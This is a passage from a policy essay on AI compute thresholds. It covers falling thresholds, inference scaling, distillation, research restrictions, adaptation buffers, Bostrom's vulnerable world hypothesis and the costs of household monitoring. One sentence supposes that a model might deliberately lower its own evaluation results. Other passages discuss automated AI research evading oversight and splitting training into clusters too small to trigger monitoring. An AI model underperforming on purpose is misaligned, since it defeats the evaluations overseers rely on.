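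She would replace the fixed threshold with one set at a percentile of the models released each year, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from an AI company that draws on her essay, makes a similar case for moving thresholds. A percentile would keep the rule up to date, but because it ranks models against each other, the rule would stop covering a dangerous model once enough others ranked above it.

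Ball's main objection is that a compute threshold gives AI developers, who already want to spend less on compute, another reason to find methods that need less of it. Banks, by contrast, generally want to grow even though larger banks face stricter rules. Ball would rather apply existing law to AI and develop voluntary standards for testing models, keeping at most a reporting requirement for frontier-scale computing.

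Defenders of thresholds answer that the alternatives are worse or come too late. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, then rely mainly on evaluations of those models to decide what developers must do. Officials can estimate compute before training starts, but they can test capabilities only once a model exists, and a developer or the model itself might deliberately lower the test results. Heim and Koessler also considered "effective compute", which multiplies the FLOP used by the gain from better algorithms. This would correct for efficiency automatically, but to calculate it, regulators would have to agree on a performance test and obtain companies' trade secrets.

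The AI news site Transformer makes a similar reply in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. It argues that measures such as a model's number of users or its cost track performance less well than compute does, and that many are available only after release. It also argues that developers are very unlikely to hide training from the government, because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie about it. That second argument is convincing for a reporting rule at the frontier but fails for a falling threshold, because far more people can afford to hide a training run that costs $46,000.

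Mistakes in a compute threshold matter more when it sets a ban than when it serves as a first filter, because a ban has no second check for models under the threshold. MIRI still proposes a compute-based ban, arguing that a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once trained. Its draft would let the parties change the low starting thresholds later and make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

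Setting the cap low at the start gains only a limited amount of time. The largest runs of 2025 used about a hundred times as much compute as the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a run at the cap would produce equally capable models after 4.2 years, or after 2.6 years if it improved sixfold a year. MIRI would also freeze training methods, with inspectors checking that runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP used only algorithms that existed before the treaty. The cap could stay fixed if this worked everywhere, but inspectors can't check clusters they haven't found.

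If the ban on new methods failed, the parties would have to lower the thresholds, and the lower threshold would soon affect hobbyists. MIRI set that threshold, for mandatory reporting, at 10^22 FLOP partly so that ordinary users wouldn't cross it by accident. The gaming GPU assumed earlier would need more than three years to reach it. After three years of cuts, the same GPU would reach the threshold in 43 days if it had been cut to a third of its value each year, and in about five days if it had been cut to a sixth.

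Political pressure would probably push the threshold up. People notice a threshold that is too low because it stops them doing something useful, but they may not notice one that is too high until someone has trained a dangerous model. Manufacturers repeatedly asked the government to loosen the export limits of the 1990s, which rose almost a thousandfold in ten years.

### Running a model for longer

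Reasoning models also weaken a training threshold, because they make up for less training with more inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU Act, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary approach, and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, warns in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that shifting compute from training to inference could undermine rules that count only training compute.

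In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped models by training compute and used public benchmark results to compare how many tokens each group needed to reach a given score. On graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. He did the work during a MIRI fellowship, and it doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

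He concludes that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). The two token counts differ only about 14-fold, so the increase may be smaller. It may be smaller still when measured in FLOP, because models trained with less compute are often smaller and use fewer FLOP per token. On this evidence, a developer just under a threshold can match a model trained with perhaps ten times the compute, at least on some tasks, by using more compute for each answer.

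Running a model for longer can make up for only some of a shortfall in training compute. Scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, and models with more training compute did better at any given number. He therefore doubts that anyone could make a 10^24 FLOP model perform like a 10^27 FLOP one just by running it longer. He also compared two open models from OpenAI, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train. The larger model gained five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on another test. These estimates use only two settings per model, so they show that the benefit of running a model longer varies between tasks, but not by how much.

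A careful regulator would therefore set a training threshold about ten times lower than one based on capability alone. In the worked example, the threshold after three years would be 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP at the lower rate and 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP at the higher rate. Sixteen H100s could perform the first amount of computation in 27 days and the second in under four days. Part of this tenfold correction may count the same gain twice, because recent efficiency estimates already include some reasoning models.

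Longer inference can also improve the next model. A developer can have a model work at length on many problems, keep the best answers, and train a model of similar size on them. The new model then gives better answers quickly, and the developer can repeat the process. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for this exist. The cost of running a standard set of tests at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year, though his other ways of averaging give figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. His data can't show whether companies are repeatedly training models this way.

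Whether a threshold covers synthetic data and fine-tuning depends on what the law counts. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training a model of the same size on it, so if a developer keeps one answer in thirty, producing the data takes ten times as much compute as the training. The preamble to the EU AI Act says the total should include both synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning typically added around 1% to the compute used and other companies often do it later. That was sensible in mid-2024, but the reasoning models released since then get much of their ability from training done after pre-training.

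### Starting from someone else's model

Distillation creates a similar gap, because a company could train a large model above 10^25 FLOP and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold. The law firm Fenwick's note *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that this may not work in the EU, because the AI Act also allows regulators to classify a model by benchmarks and other evidence of its capabilities. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled models directly if they cost more than $5 million to make.

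Regulators could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but then even a tiny student would count as a frontier model. They would also need to know where the training data came from, which is realistic when one company makes both models but much less so when someone trains on answers collected from a public website.

Reusing an existing model raises the same accounting problem. Someone who adds 10^22 FLOP of training to an open model that took 4 × 10^24 has a model well above the draft treaty's cap, but has used only a hundredth of the permitted amount. A rule that counted the total would forbid almost any change to such a model, but one that counted only the addition would leave out most of the training that made it capable. The treaty's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is a compromise, and it too would need to be lowered as fine-tuning methods improved.

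Watching inference directly would close some of these gaps. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting it and finds that commercial technology already supports fifteen of them. But the ratings apply to large commercial providers, and Ansari treats models run on people's own hardware as a gap in coverage. None of the twenty is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the models itself.

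## What could keep the threshold high or make a ban less necessary?

Governments could try to slow algorithmic progress so that a high compute threshold keeps working for longer, instead of lowering the threshold every year as algorithms improve. They could also prepare for dangerous capabilities so that fewer of them need to be banned.

### Acting while the choice remains

Barnett wrote *The Closing Window* for governments that haven't decided to restrain AI but may want to later. He lists 15 developments, in four groups, that could take that choice away, and judges how hard each development would be to reverse.

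| Group | Developments | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips spread too widely to track, or new factories appear that nobody tracks | Difficult |
| | Owners defeat the monitoring of chips | Possible |
| Training threshold | Better algorithms, or a new kind of AI that needs less training | Almost impossible |
| | Training spreads across many small sites, or limits on research fail | Difficult |
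| Dangerous models | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can run without people | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, or power spreads among more countries | Difficult |
| | AI companies gain influence, states refuse inspections, or nobody enforces the rules | Possible |

Advances in algorithms are almost impossible to reverse because nobody can make researchers forget a published method. Training a dangerous model is also almost impossible to reverse, even if the developer keeps it private and later deletes it. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in saved checkpoints, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

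Barnett recommends measures well short of a ban. Governments would find out where existing AI chips are, require new ones to report their location, and let chipmaking equipment go only to countries likely to accept inspections later. They would encourage small buyers to rent computing from cloud providers instead of owning chips, and require developers to report dangerous capabilities. The United States and China would also begin to share information about their data centres. He wants governments to start early because a government would have no clear sign that it was about to lose its chance to act.

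The advice on renting addresses a weakness in the draft treaty. By the earlier estimate, groups too small to register under it own about 0.6 million H100e at 100,000 sites, and each laboratory that rents instead leaves one fewer site to find. MIRI also reports a finding by Rahman that a developer could exceed 10^26 FLOP with under $4 billion of hardware, divided into clusters each too small to trigger monitoring. But these steps only make chips easier to count, and the compute needed for a dangerous model would keep falling.

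### Would limits on chips slow algorithms too?

If researchers needed large computers to invent better algorithms, a limit on chips would slow algorithmic progress too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this on 36 innovations used to pre-train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original publication to add up the operations in all the experiments it reported and work out the speed of the hardware they ran on.

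The table gives four of his examples. The third column uses the speed assumed earlier for a gaming GPU and doesn't account for its memory limits.

| Innovation | Operations in the experiments | Time on one gaming GPU | Speed of the hardware used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into pieces of words | 9 × 10^18 | 1 day | 0.02 H100e |
| The transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 5 days | 0.09 H100e |
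| FlashAttention | 6 × 10^20 | 72 days | 2.6 H100e |
| ZeRO, which divides the memory needed for training among many chips | Negligible | Not applicable | 50 H100e |

ZeRO is one of nine innovations that took almost no operations to test. Most of these do the same calculations more efficiently, so their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to show that the results were correct. Testing some of them still required many chips at once.

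Barnett also found that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit on total operations equal to those used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The draft treaty lets anyone keep 16 H100s unregistered, so its hardware rule would not have restricted most of this research. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

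Tight limits may matter more in future. The number of operations used to develop a typical innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of hardware grew 2.1-fold. If those trends continued, the median innovation of 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. Excluding innovations that need almost no operations, the median would also need about 10^24 FLOP, which is the draft's cap on training. However, these trends describe researchers at well-supplied laboratories, who would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner under a cap.

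The study also undercounts in some ways, because it leaves out failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale, and everything closed laboratories don't publish. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites engineers who say that many ideas work in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. A researcher with a few hidden chips could therefore invent plenty of methods without knowing which would improve a large model. That uncertainty protects a ban less as training requires less compute, because someone who plans to train on sixteen H100s can test a method on those same chips.

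### Restricting the research itself

Because chip limits leave so much research possible, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also stop research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and research that makes a ban easier to evade, such as better methods for training across scattered sites. Barnett thinks governments would need some restriction of this kind for any halt longer than a few months.

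The main attraction of watching researchers is that there are few of them. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number who matter, though his range runs from thousands, if only the technical staff of leading companies count, to tens of millions, if every software engineer does. By comparison, the earlier census found about 7 million owners of gaming GPUs with at least 24 GB of memory.

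Scher lists 28 ways to check that researchers comply, without deciding which research to forbid. At known AI companies, inspectors could work on site full-time, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. An AI system could read the company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Researchers could also be required to register their plans and submit results for review before publishing.

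Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most useful for finding secret projects, and would offer whistleblowers money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also let international inspectors search suspected sites. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no country has used that right.

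Inspectors at large data centres could also compare the code for each training run with methods known before the ban. A group that had secretly invented a better method would then reveal it by using it on a monitored cluster, though it could still use the method on its own hidden chips.

Scher guesses that prison sentences and social stigma would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its former level, and calls the figure speculative. The next table shows how long the compute needed for a fixed capability would then take to fall tenfold, if it had been falling threefold or sixteenfold a year before the cut. In the last column, progress falls only with the square root of effort, as it might if many researchers now duplicate each other's work.

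| Effort that continues | Progress falls in proportion (3x / 16x) | Progress falls with the square root (3x / 16x) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 years / 10 months | 2.1 years / 10 months |
| 10% | 21 years / 8 years | 7 years / 2.6 years |
| 1% | 210 years / 83 years | 21 years / 8 years |

Even the least favourable case with reduced effort triples the time available, so a research ban could be valuable even if it were imperfectly enforced. But it would have to control ideas, which is much harder than controlling chips. An important improvement may fit in a few lines of code, and researchers can move to countries that refuse inspections. Officials would also have to predict which work in mathematics or computer science might later improve AI, which Scher admits is difficult. The United States classifies nuclear weapon designs by default, but computer scientists are used to publishing their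 code.

Automated AI research would weaken the restrictions further. Today a secret project needs skilled people, who might talk to a friend, fail an interview or report their employer. Once a model can do their work, the project needs only the model and some chips. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty starts. He sees one advantage in that people object less to closely monitoring an AI system than to closely monitoring a person, but this helps only on chips the inspectors know about.

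Governments could try to prevent such models from existing. Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring a low score on tests of AI research skill. But a low score would be weak evidence that a model lacks this skill, because evaluators can't yet determine how capable it could become with further training or better instructions. The rule would also have to take effect before the first capable model is built, since that model's weights could be copied.

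### Preparing before a capability spreads

Some policy researchers would put more effort into making dangerous capabilities less harmful. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. They argue that controlling who develops AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones.

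Adaptation takes time, and the delay before smaller developers can match the biggest spenders may provide some of it. Pilz and colleagues want governments to make the leading developers test for dangerous capabilities during that delay and share the results, so that others can build defences.

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". She was responding to a proposal to keep terrorists from ever getting models they could misuse. She imagines a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner would use the buffer to strengthen society's defences, many of which don't involve AI.

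Screening orders for synthetic DNA could make a ban less necessary. Someone who used a model to design a dangerous virus would still need the physical DNA, and many people would have to order it. The supplier can compare the order with known pathogens and check who the customer is. This works whether the model ran in a data centre or on a laptop, and there are far fewer DNA suppliers than laptop owners. Screening fails if a supplier doesn't do it, or if the design is too new to resemble any known pathogen. Toner therefore also proposes stockpiling protective equipment and investing in vaccines that work against many pathogens.

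Computer security depends more on speed. Even if a leading developer's model finds a flaw first, someone has to write the fix and users have to install it. The attacks on Firefox described earlier exploited the time between those two steps. Patching protects people only if they update quickly, and hospitals and power companies often can't. Defensive AI could work faster, but Pilz and colleagues warn that it might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, which would create new risks.

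The buffer is currently short. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, or by six to seven months in cyberattack skills. That is enough time to fix many individual flaws, but not to rebuild the security of a power grid.

Keeping weights private would considerably lengthen the delay before people with little hardware could obtain a dangerous capability. If a leading developer needed 10^26 FLOP to reach that capability and nobody released a model that had it, someone training for 90 days on sixteen unregistered H100s would have to wait for the compute requirement to fall about 800-fold. That would take six years if the requirement fell threefold a year, and nearly two and a half if it fell sixteenfold a year. Rival companies with large clusters would reach the capability much sooner, so all of them would have to keep their weights private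 too. Toner supports delays of this kind. She also wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities, so that work on defences can begin earlier.

Preparation cannot stop every kind of harm. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model designing a toxic agent that a somewhat stronger model might not easily find a cure for. They concede that defences and compute oversight may both be inadequate if a model lets one person cause significant harm, or if nobody can control the model. In those cases they would consider stopping whole areas of research.

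Toner limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that society could adapt to machines more capable than humans, because it has no experience of them. Adaptation could therefore reduce the number of capabilities that require the threshold to keep falling, particularly where an attacker still has to buy something or break into something, but it offers little help with superintelligence.

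### Can a society stop before it has to monitor homes?

If no defence can stop a capability, the cost of a ban depends on whether the compute that capability requires must keep falling. Optimists point out that algorithms and chips improve only because people pay for the work. Governments can't undo past progress, but they could decline to fund further work and forbid its publication. Most large advances have come from an industry whose enormous budgets would shrink if the work became illegal and shameful. Household computers might still become a threat eventually, but governments could use the years before then to introduce chips that run only approved programs, as many phones and game consoles already do.

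*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) makes a similar case. It defends Plan A, a proposed US–China agreement that would track AI chips in factories and data centres and leave households alone. By Plan A's estimate, training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, which according to the essay would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth, governments could tax the devices or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI. *Plan A* itself, by the AI Futures Project, lists another option, modelled on arms control, in which countries would agree to limit how many GPUs they own or acquire.

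The 5–10% figure is reassuring only while algorithms stay about as good as they are now. If the compute needed fell a thousandfold, a few hundred thousand devices would be enough for a model of the same ability. Plan A would also make companies publish the research behind their models, so that no country or company gains a runaway lead. That would help spread the improvements that reduce the compute needed, whereas Scher would keep such methods secret.

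Sceptics doubt that governments could stop the research. Half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed no more than eight H100s, and the kind of brain-like algorithm Byrnes expects might come mostly from theory. A halt to chip progress would be easier to enforce, because few factories can make advanced chips, but it would also hold back graphics, engineering and science. Another proposal is to make chips that run only approved programs, but Scher notes that the closest precedent, copy protection for films and software, has a poor record.

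Both sides cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. Optimists say that governments have kept most people from working on cheaper ways to build a bomb. Sceptics reply that physicists have published research on enriching uranium with lasers since the 1970s, even though a cheap version would make secret weapons programmes easier. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear controls have taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. A better algorithm needs no rare material, so controls on algorithms would lack that advantage.

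A society could choose to stop, as the optimists say, but it would have to choose long before home computers became dangerous. As noted earlier, chips that meter their own use would take an estimated 5.5 to 8 years to go from the start of development to wide deployment, and redesigned consumer chips would probably take at least as long. For a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, a gaming GPU could do the training 8.6 years from now if the requirement fell threefold a year, or 5.3 years from now if it fell sixfold. At the slower rate, the new chips would arrive just in time if work on them began now. At the faster rate, they would arrive too late unless governments had also slowed AI research, and people would still own many of the old cards.

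## Who bears the cost of monitoring, and who gains power from it?

An enforcement budget covers inspectors, equipment and investigations. It leaves out what owners lose when a government monitors them, such as privacy and the freedom to buy a computer without permission. It also leaves out the power officials gain over everyone else. The owners' losses and the officials' power both grow as the ban reaches smaller machines.

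### Costs outside the budget

| Scale at which the cost begins | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres above 10,000 H100e | Leaks of trade secrets | About 100 owners and their cloud customers |
| Clusters of 16 to 10,000 H100e | Delayed research and fixed paperwork | About 20,000 universities, companies and laboratories |
| Gaming GPUs and workstations | Identity checks and refused purchases | About 7 million owners, plus new buyers |
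| Ordinary computers and phones | Lost privacy and wrongful investigations | Nearly everyone |

AI developers often hide how much compute they used for a leading model, sometimes even from most of their own staff. Sastry and colleagues warn that if a regulator collected that figure and it leaked, competitors and rival countries could work out what copying the model would cost. Details of how a data centre is laid out and run could also help an attacker. Such leaks would do serious harm, but to companies that can pay for lawyers and security. Ordinary people would hardly notice identity checks on the largest cloud customers. In early 2024, renting enough compute for 10^26 FLOP cost at least $100 million, far more than any university laboratory or start-up could afford.

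The draft treaty's lower limits are where it would begin to burden small organisations. Developers would need approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. At the prices MIRI uses, a run of that size costs around $10,000, which many research groups can afford. A large company can employ someone to handle applications, but a doctoral student might lose months waiting for an answer. If the limit fell tenfold, the rule would cover $1,000 experiments. Sastry and colleagues point out that digital technology has driven growth partly because people could use computers without asking permission.

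If licensing extended to gaming GPUs, refused purchases would become common. About 8 million cards with 24 GB or more of memory are in use, and they last four years, so shops sell roughly two million a year. If officials wrongly refused 1% of buyers, about 20,000 people a year would have to appeal or go without.

Monitoring ordinary computers would expose much more about people's lives than monitoring data centers, because people use their own computers to manage their health, do their jobs, talk to friends and take part in politics. Mistaken suspicion would probably fall most often on people who use their computers in unusual but legal ways, such as film editors, scientists and hobbyists who run small AI models. Losing the use of a computer during an investigation would also be harder on a household, which may have only one, than on a company, which can usually keep working on its other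 machines.

### Bostrom's argument for extreme surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what a society would have to do if mass destruction became easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

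Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a bomb needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard could not have contained this discovery. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would have made people wonder why, and scientists abroad would have found the method anyway. The government could have confiscated glass and batteries, but never all of them. Extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities. In the optimistic version, society survives without glass or electricity, under constant police raids and a network of paid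 informants.

The hypothesis itself is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- No institution can reliably solve the most serious problems between states.
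- People have very diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's people die, or that world output falls by more than half and stays that low for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom calls the few people who want destruction the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they plausibly number more than one in a million, or over 8,000 worldwide. Punishment doesn't deter them. Persuasion helps little if one person can cause a catastrophe, because dissuading half of them still leaves thousands. He guesses that halving the group would cut the risk from cheap destructive technologies by only 5–10%. Controls on materials fail if the materials are already widely available. The remaining option is surveillance close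 enough to stop an attack while someone is preparing it.

Bostrom illustrates this with an imagined "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck, given the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to AI systems. If the software flags something suspicious, an official watches the feed and can question the wearer or send the police.

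Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP if the tag cost about $140 per person a year. The $140 figure illustrates an affordable price and is not an engineering estimate. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total is about $1.1 trillion, which is below 1% of GDP if GDP is adjusted for price differences between countries, but slightly above 1% at market exchange rates. The earlier estimates for monitoring household computers were between $2 and $90 per device, so $140 for a far more intrusive system may be optimistic. A flat charge would also be very unequal, taking about an eighth of the income of someone living on $3 a day. Bostrom suggests that the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes, but that depends on it working as intended.

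He adds that surveillance can prevent an attack only if preparation takes long enough, is visible, and looks different from permitted behaviour. Training a model at home might take long enough, but running a downloaded one would not. The tag would show officials what its wearer typed even if the wearer used encryption, but the officials would still have to recognise the model.

Bostrom says little about the disadvantages of such a system because he considers them well known, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. He does warn that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let a majority impose its views on every part of life, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never let anyone try a better alternative. Even an unused system would be dangerous, because it would offer "turnkey totalitarianism" to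 whoever took control of it later.

### Replies to Bostrom

A comment on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only under specific conditions, such as a technology that lets one malicious person start a pandemic that kills billions. Critics sometimes overlook those conditions and treat the panopticon as a recommendation. More serious critics question how likely the conditions are, or whether surveillance would help.

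In a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had never seen data showing that small groups were becoming more destructive. He also worries that extreme but unlikely scenarios make a poor basis for policy, since people can imagine equally extreme dangers from too much government. The lack of such a trend is a good reason to doubt that a black ball is close, but it is weaker evidence against one existing, because "easy nukes" would have arrived without any gradual rise in the harm that individuals could do.

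The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want a global catastrophe and that technology need not keep advancing. The first point is little reassurance if one person could cause a catastrophe. The second matters more for AI, because a ban would aim to stop the technology from advancing.

In *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, Ćirković (2025) proposes two alternatives to expanding surveillance. Societies could map possible technologies in advance to avoid the dangerous ones, and they could reduce the number of people who want destruction. He fears that expanding surveillance would increase that number, because it could slide towards totalitarianism and radicalise more people, which would create a need for still more surveillance. The "Ye Wenjie effect" is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat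 her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković's main illustration is fictional and he doesn't measure the effect, but even a small effect would matter if a single attacker could cause a catastrophe.

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask who would decide what threatens humanity. They warn that a "global security elite" could pursue its own interests in humanity's name, within the existing hierarchy of states. The draft treaty partly supports this concern, because it would require researchers everywhere to get approval from American and Chinese inspectors for certain training runs.

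*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) proposes a rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even without stronger policing. Nielsen believed this for most of his life but now takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously. He thinks any new arrangement should keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions while making protective technology more rewarding than dangerous technology. One option he raises is a tax on the harms AI causes.

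### How household monitoring could entrench its operators

Sastry and colleagues write that control over computing is spread fairly widely today and that centralizing it would create technical and political risks. A criminal or foreign government could hijack a remote off-switch or steal the records. Companies could influence the regulator to hold back competitors. They also warn that concentrated power has often led to suppressed dissent and bad economic decisions.

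A household system would add to these risks, because its operators could decide who may compute. If people needed a licence to run a powerful computer, officials could delay a journalist's licence or revoke an opposition party's without accusing either of a crime. Their victims would have to organise a response on computers that the same officials monitored.

Operators would also have a ready excuse to exempt themselves. Sastry and colleagues note that disclosure may be particularly sensitive for government data centres, especially military ones. An exempt agency could keep AI capabilities that the law denied to everyone else and use them to analyse the records it collected.

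Those records would be useful for much more than enforcing the ban. A program that searches computers for forbidden model files could, after a small update, search for leaked documents or banned books. Officials would already have done the expensive part, which is installing it on every computer. Each fall in the compute threshold would give them another reason to extend the system, and owners could not easily tell whether an update was meant to enforce the new threshold or to do something else.

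### The case for early, narrow controls

A lack of controls can threaten freedom too. Bostrom expects that if "easy nukes" had destroyed a few great cities, the public would have supported jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He argues that a surveillance project started in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one started in a crisis. The same reasoning is more convincing for limits on large clusters, which give a government far less power to abuse than surveillance does if the limits prove unnecessary.

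A monopoly on advanced AI could be as oppressive as a surveillance state. Rulers currently depend on people to staff the police and keep the economy running. In a note, Bostrom considers a centralised AI police force that could suppress any resistance, and robots that could replace human workers. With both, rulers would have less to fear from a revolt. A ban on building such systems would protect everyone else if it applied to governments as well as companies.

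Monitoring large clusters also places most of the burden on people who already have power. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, far more than all owners of 24 GB gaming GPUs combined. Controls on the largest sites could therefore limit concentrated power, while monitoring households would mainly increase the state's power over people who have very little compute.

This defence works only if the controls stay narrow, and each fall in the threshold makes that harder.

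### Which safeguards work at household scale?

| Safeguard | Large clusters | Household computers |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data use | Practical | Weak |
| Independent oversight | Practical | Only if false alarms are very rare |
| Expiry dates | Useful | Useful, but the software may remain |
| Privacy-preserving checks | Promising | Unproven |
| Legal exclusion of consumer hardware | Not relevant | Strongest |

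Limits on data use suit large clusters because regulators can learn a lot without reading customers' data. Cloud providers already record the number and type of chips, how they are connected and how many hours they are used. On home computers, permitted and forbidden uses look so similar that investigators would want detailed records. A later government can also repeal limits on data use. During the Second World War, the US Congress lifted the confidentiality of census records, and the Census Bureau then gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

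Sastry and colleagues recommend independent oversight through court review, internal inspectors, whistleblower protection and public reports. Reviewers could keep up with a few thousand clusters, but spending an hour on each of the 10 million false alarms from household computers in the earlier example would take more than 6,000 full-time reviewers. If one in 10,000 computers raised a false alarm, about a dozen reviewers would be enough.

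Expiry dates force lawmakers to vote again on surveillance powers, but lawmakers often vote to continue them. The US Congress put an expiry date on sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review compute thresholds at least once a year, which would help remove outdated rules. A law that allows household monitoring should also require officials to remove the software and delete the records when their powers lapse, because a new government could otherwise restart the system within days.

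Privacy-preserving checks would show a regulator whether a computer had complied without revealing anything else, perhaps with a single yes or no. Nuclear inspectors have developed similar "information barriers" to check warheads without learning how they work. But someone still has to choose what the check looks for, and a failed check would still lead to a search. The hardware must also be trustworthy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that tampering need not be impossible, as long as it leaves evidence. That standard works in data centres that inspectors visit, but inspecting 150 million homes for signs of tampering would be impractical.

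Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", which would require several independent parties to consent before the monitoring system could operate and would show each official only the information they need. Sastry and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for large training runs, in which chips would start only after every party had signed a digital permission. Requiring every party's consent would make secret abuse harder, but it would also let any party block useful work. Neither arrangement would help much if one government controlled all the parties, and the parties could not vote separately on every task a household computer performs.

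The most reliable protection is to keep household computers out of the system, as Sastry and colleagues recommend. If the law excludes consumer hardware by name, officials can't add it through a routine change to a threshold, and a government that wants to include it has to make the case publicly. But the ban then can't reach a dangerous model that someone trains or runs at home.
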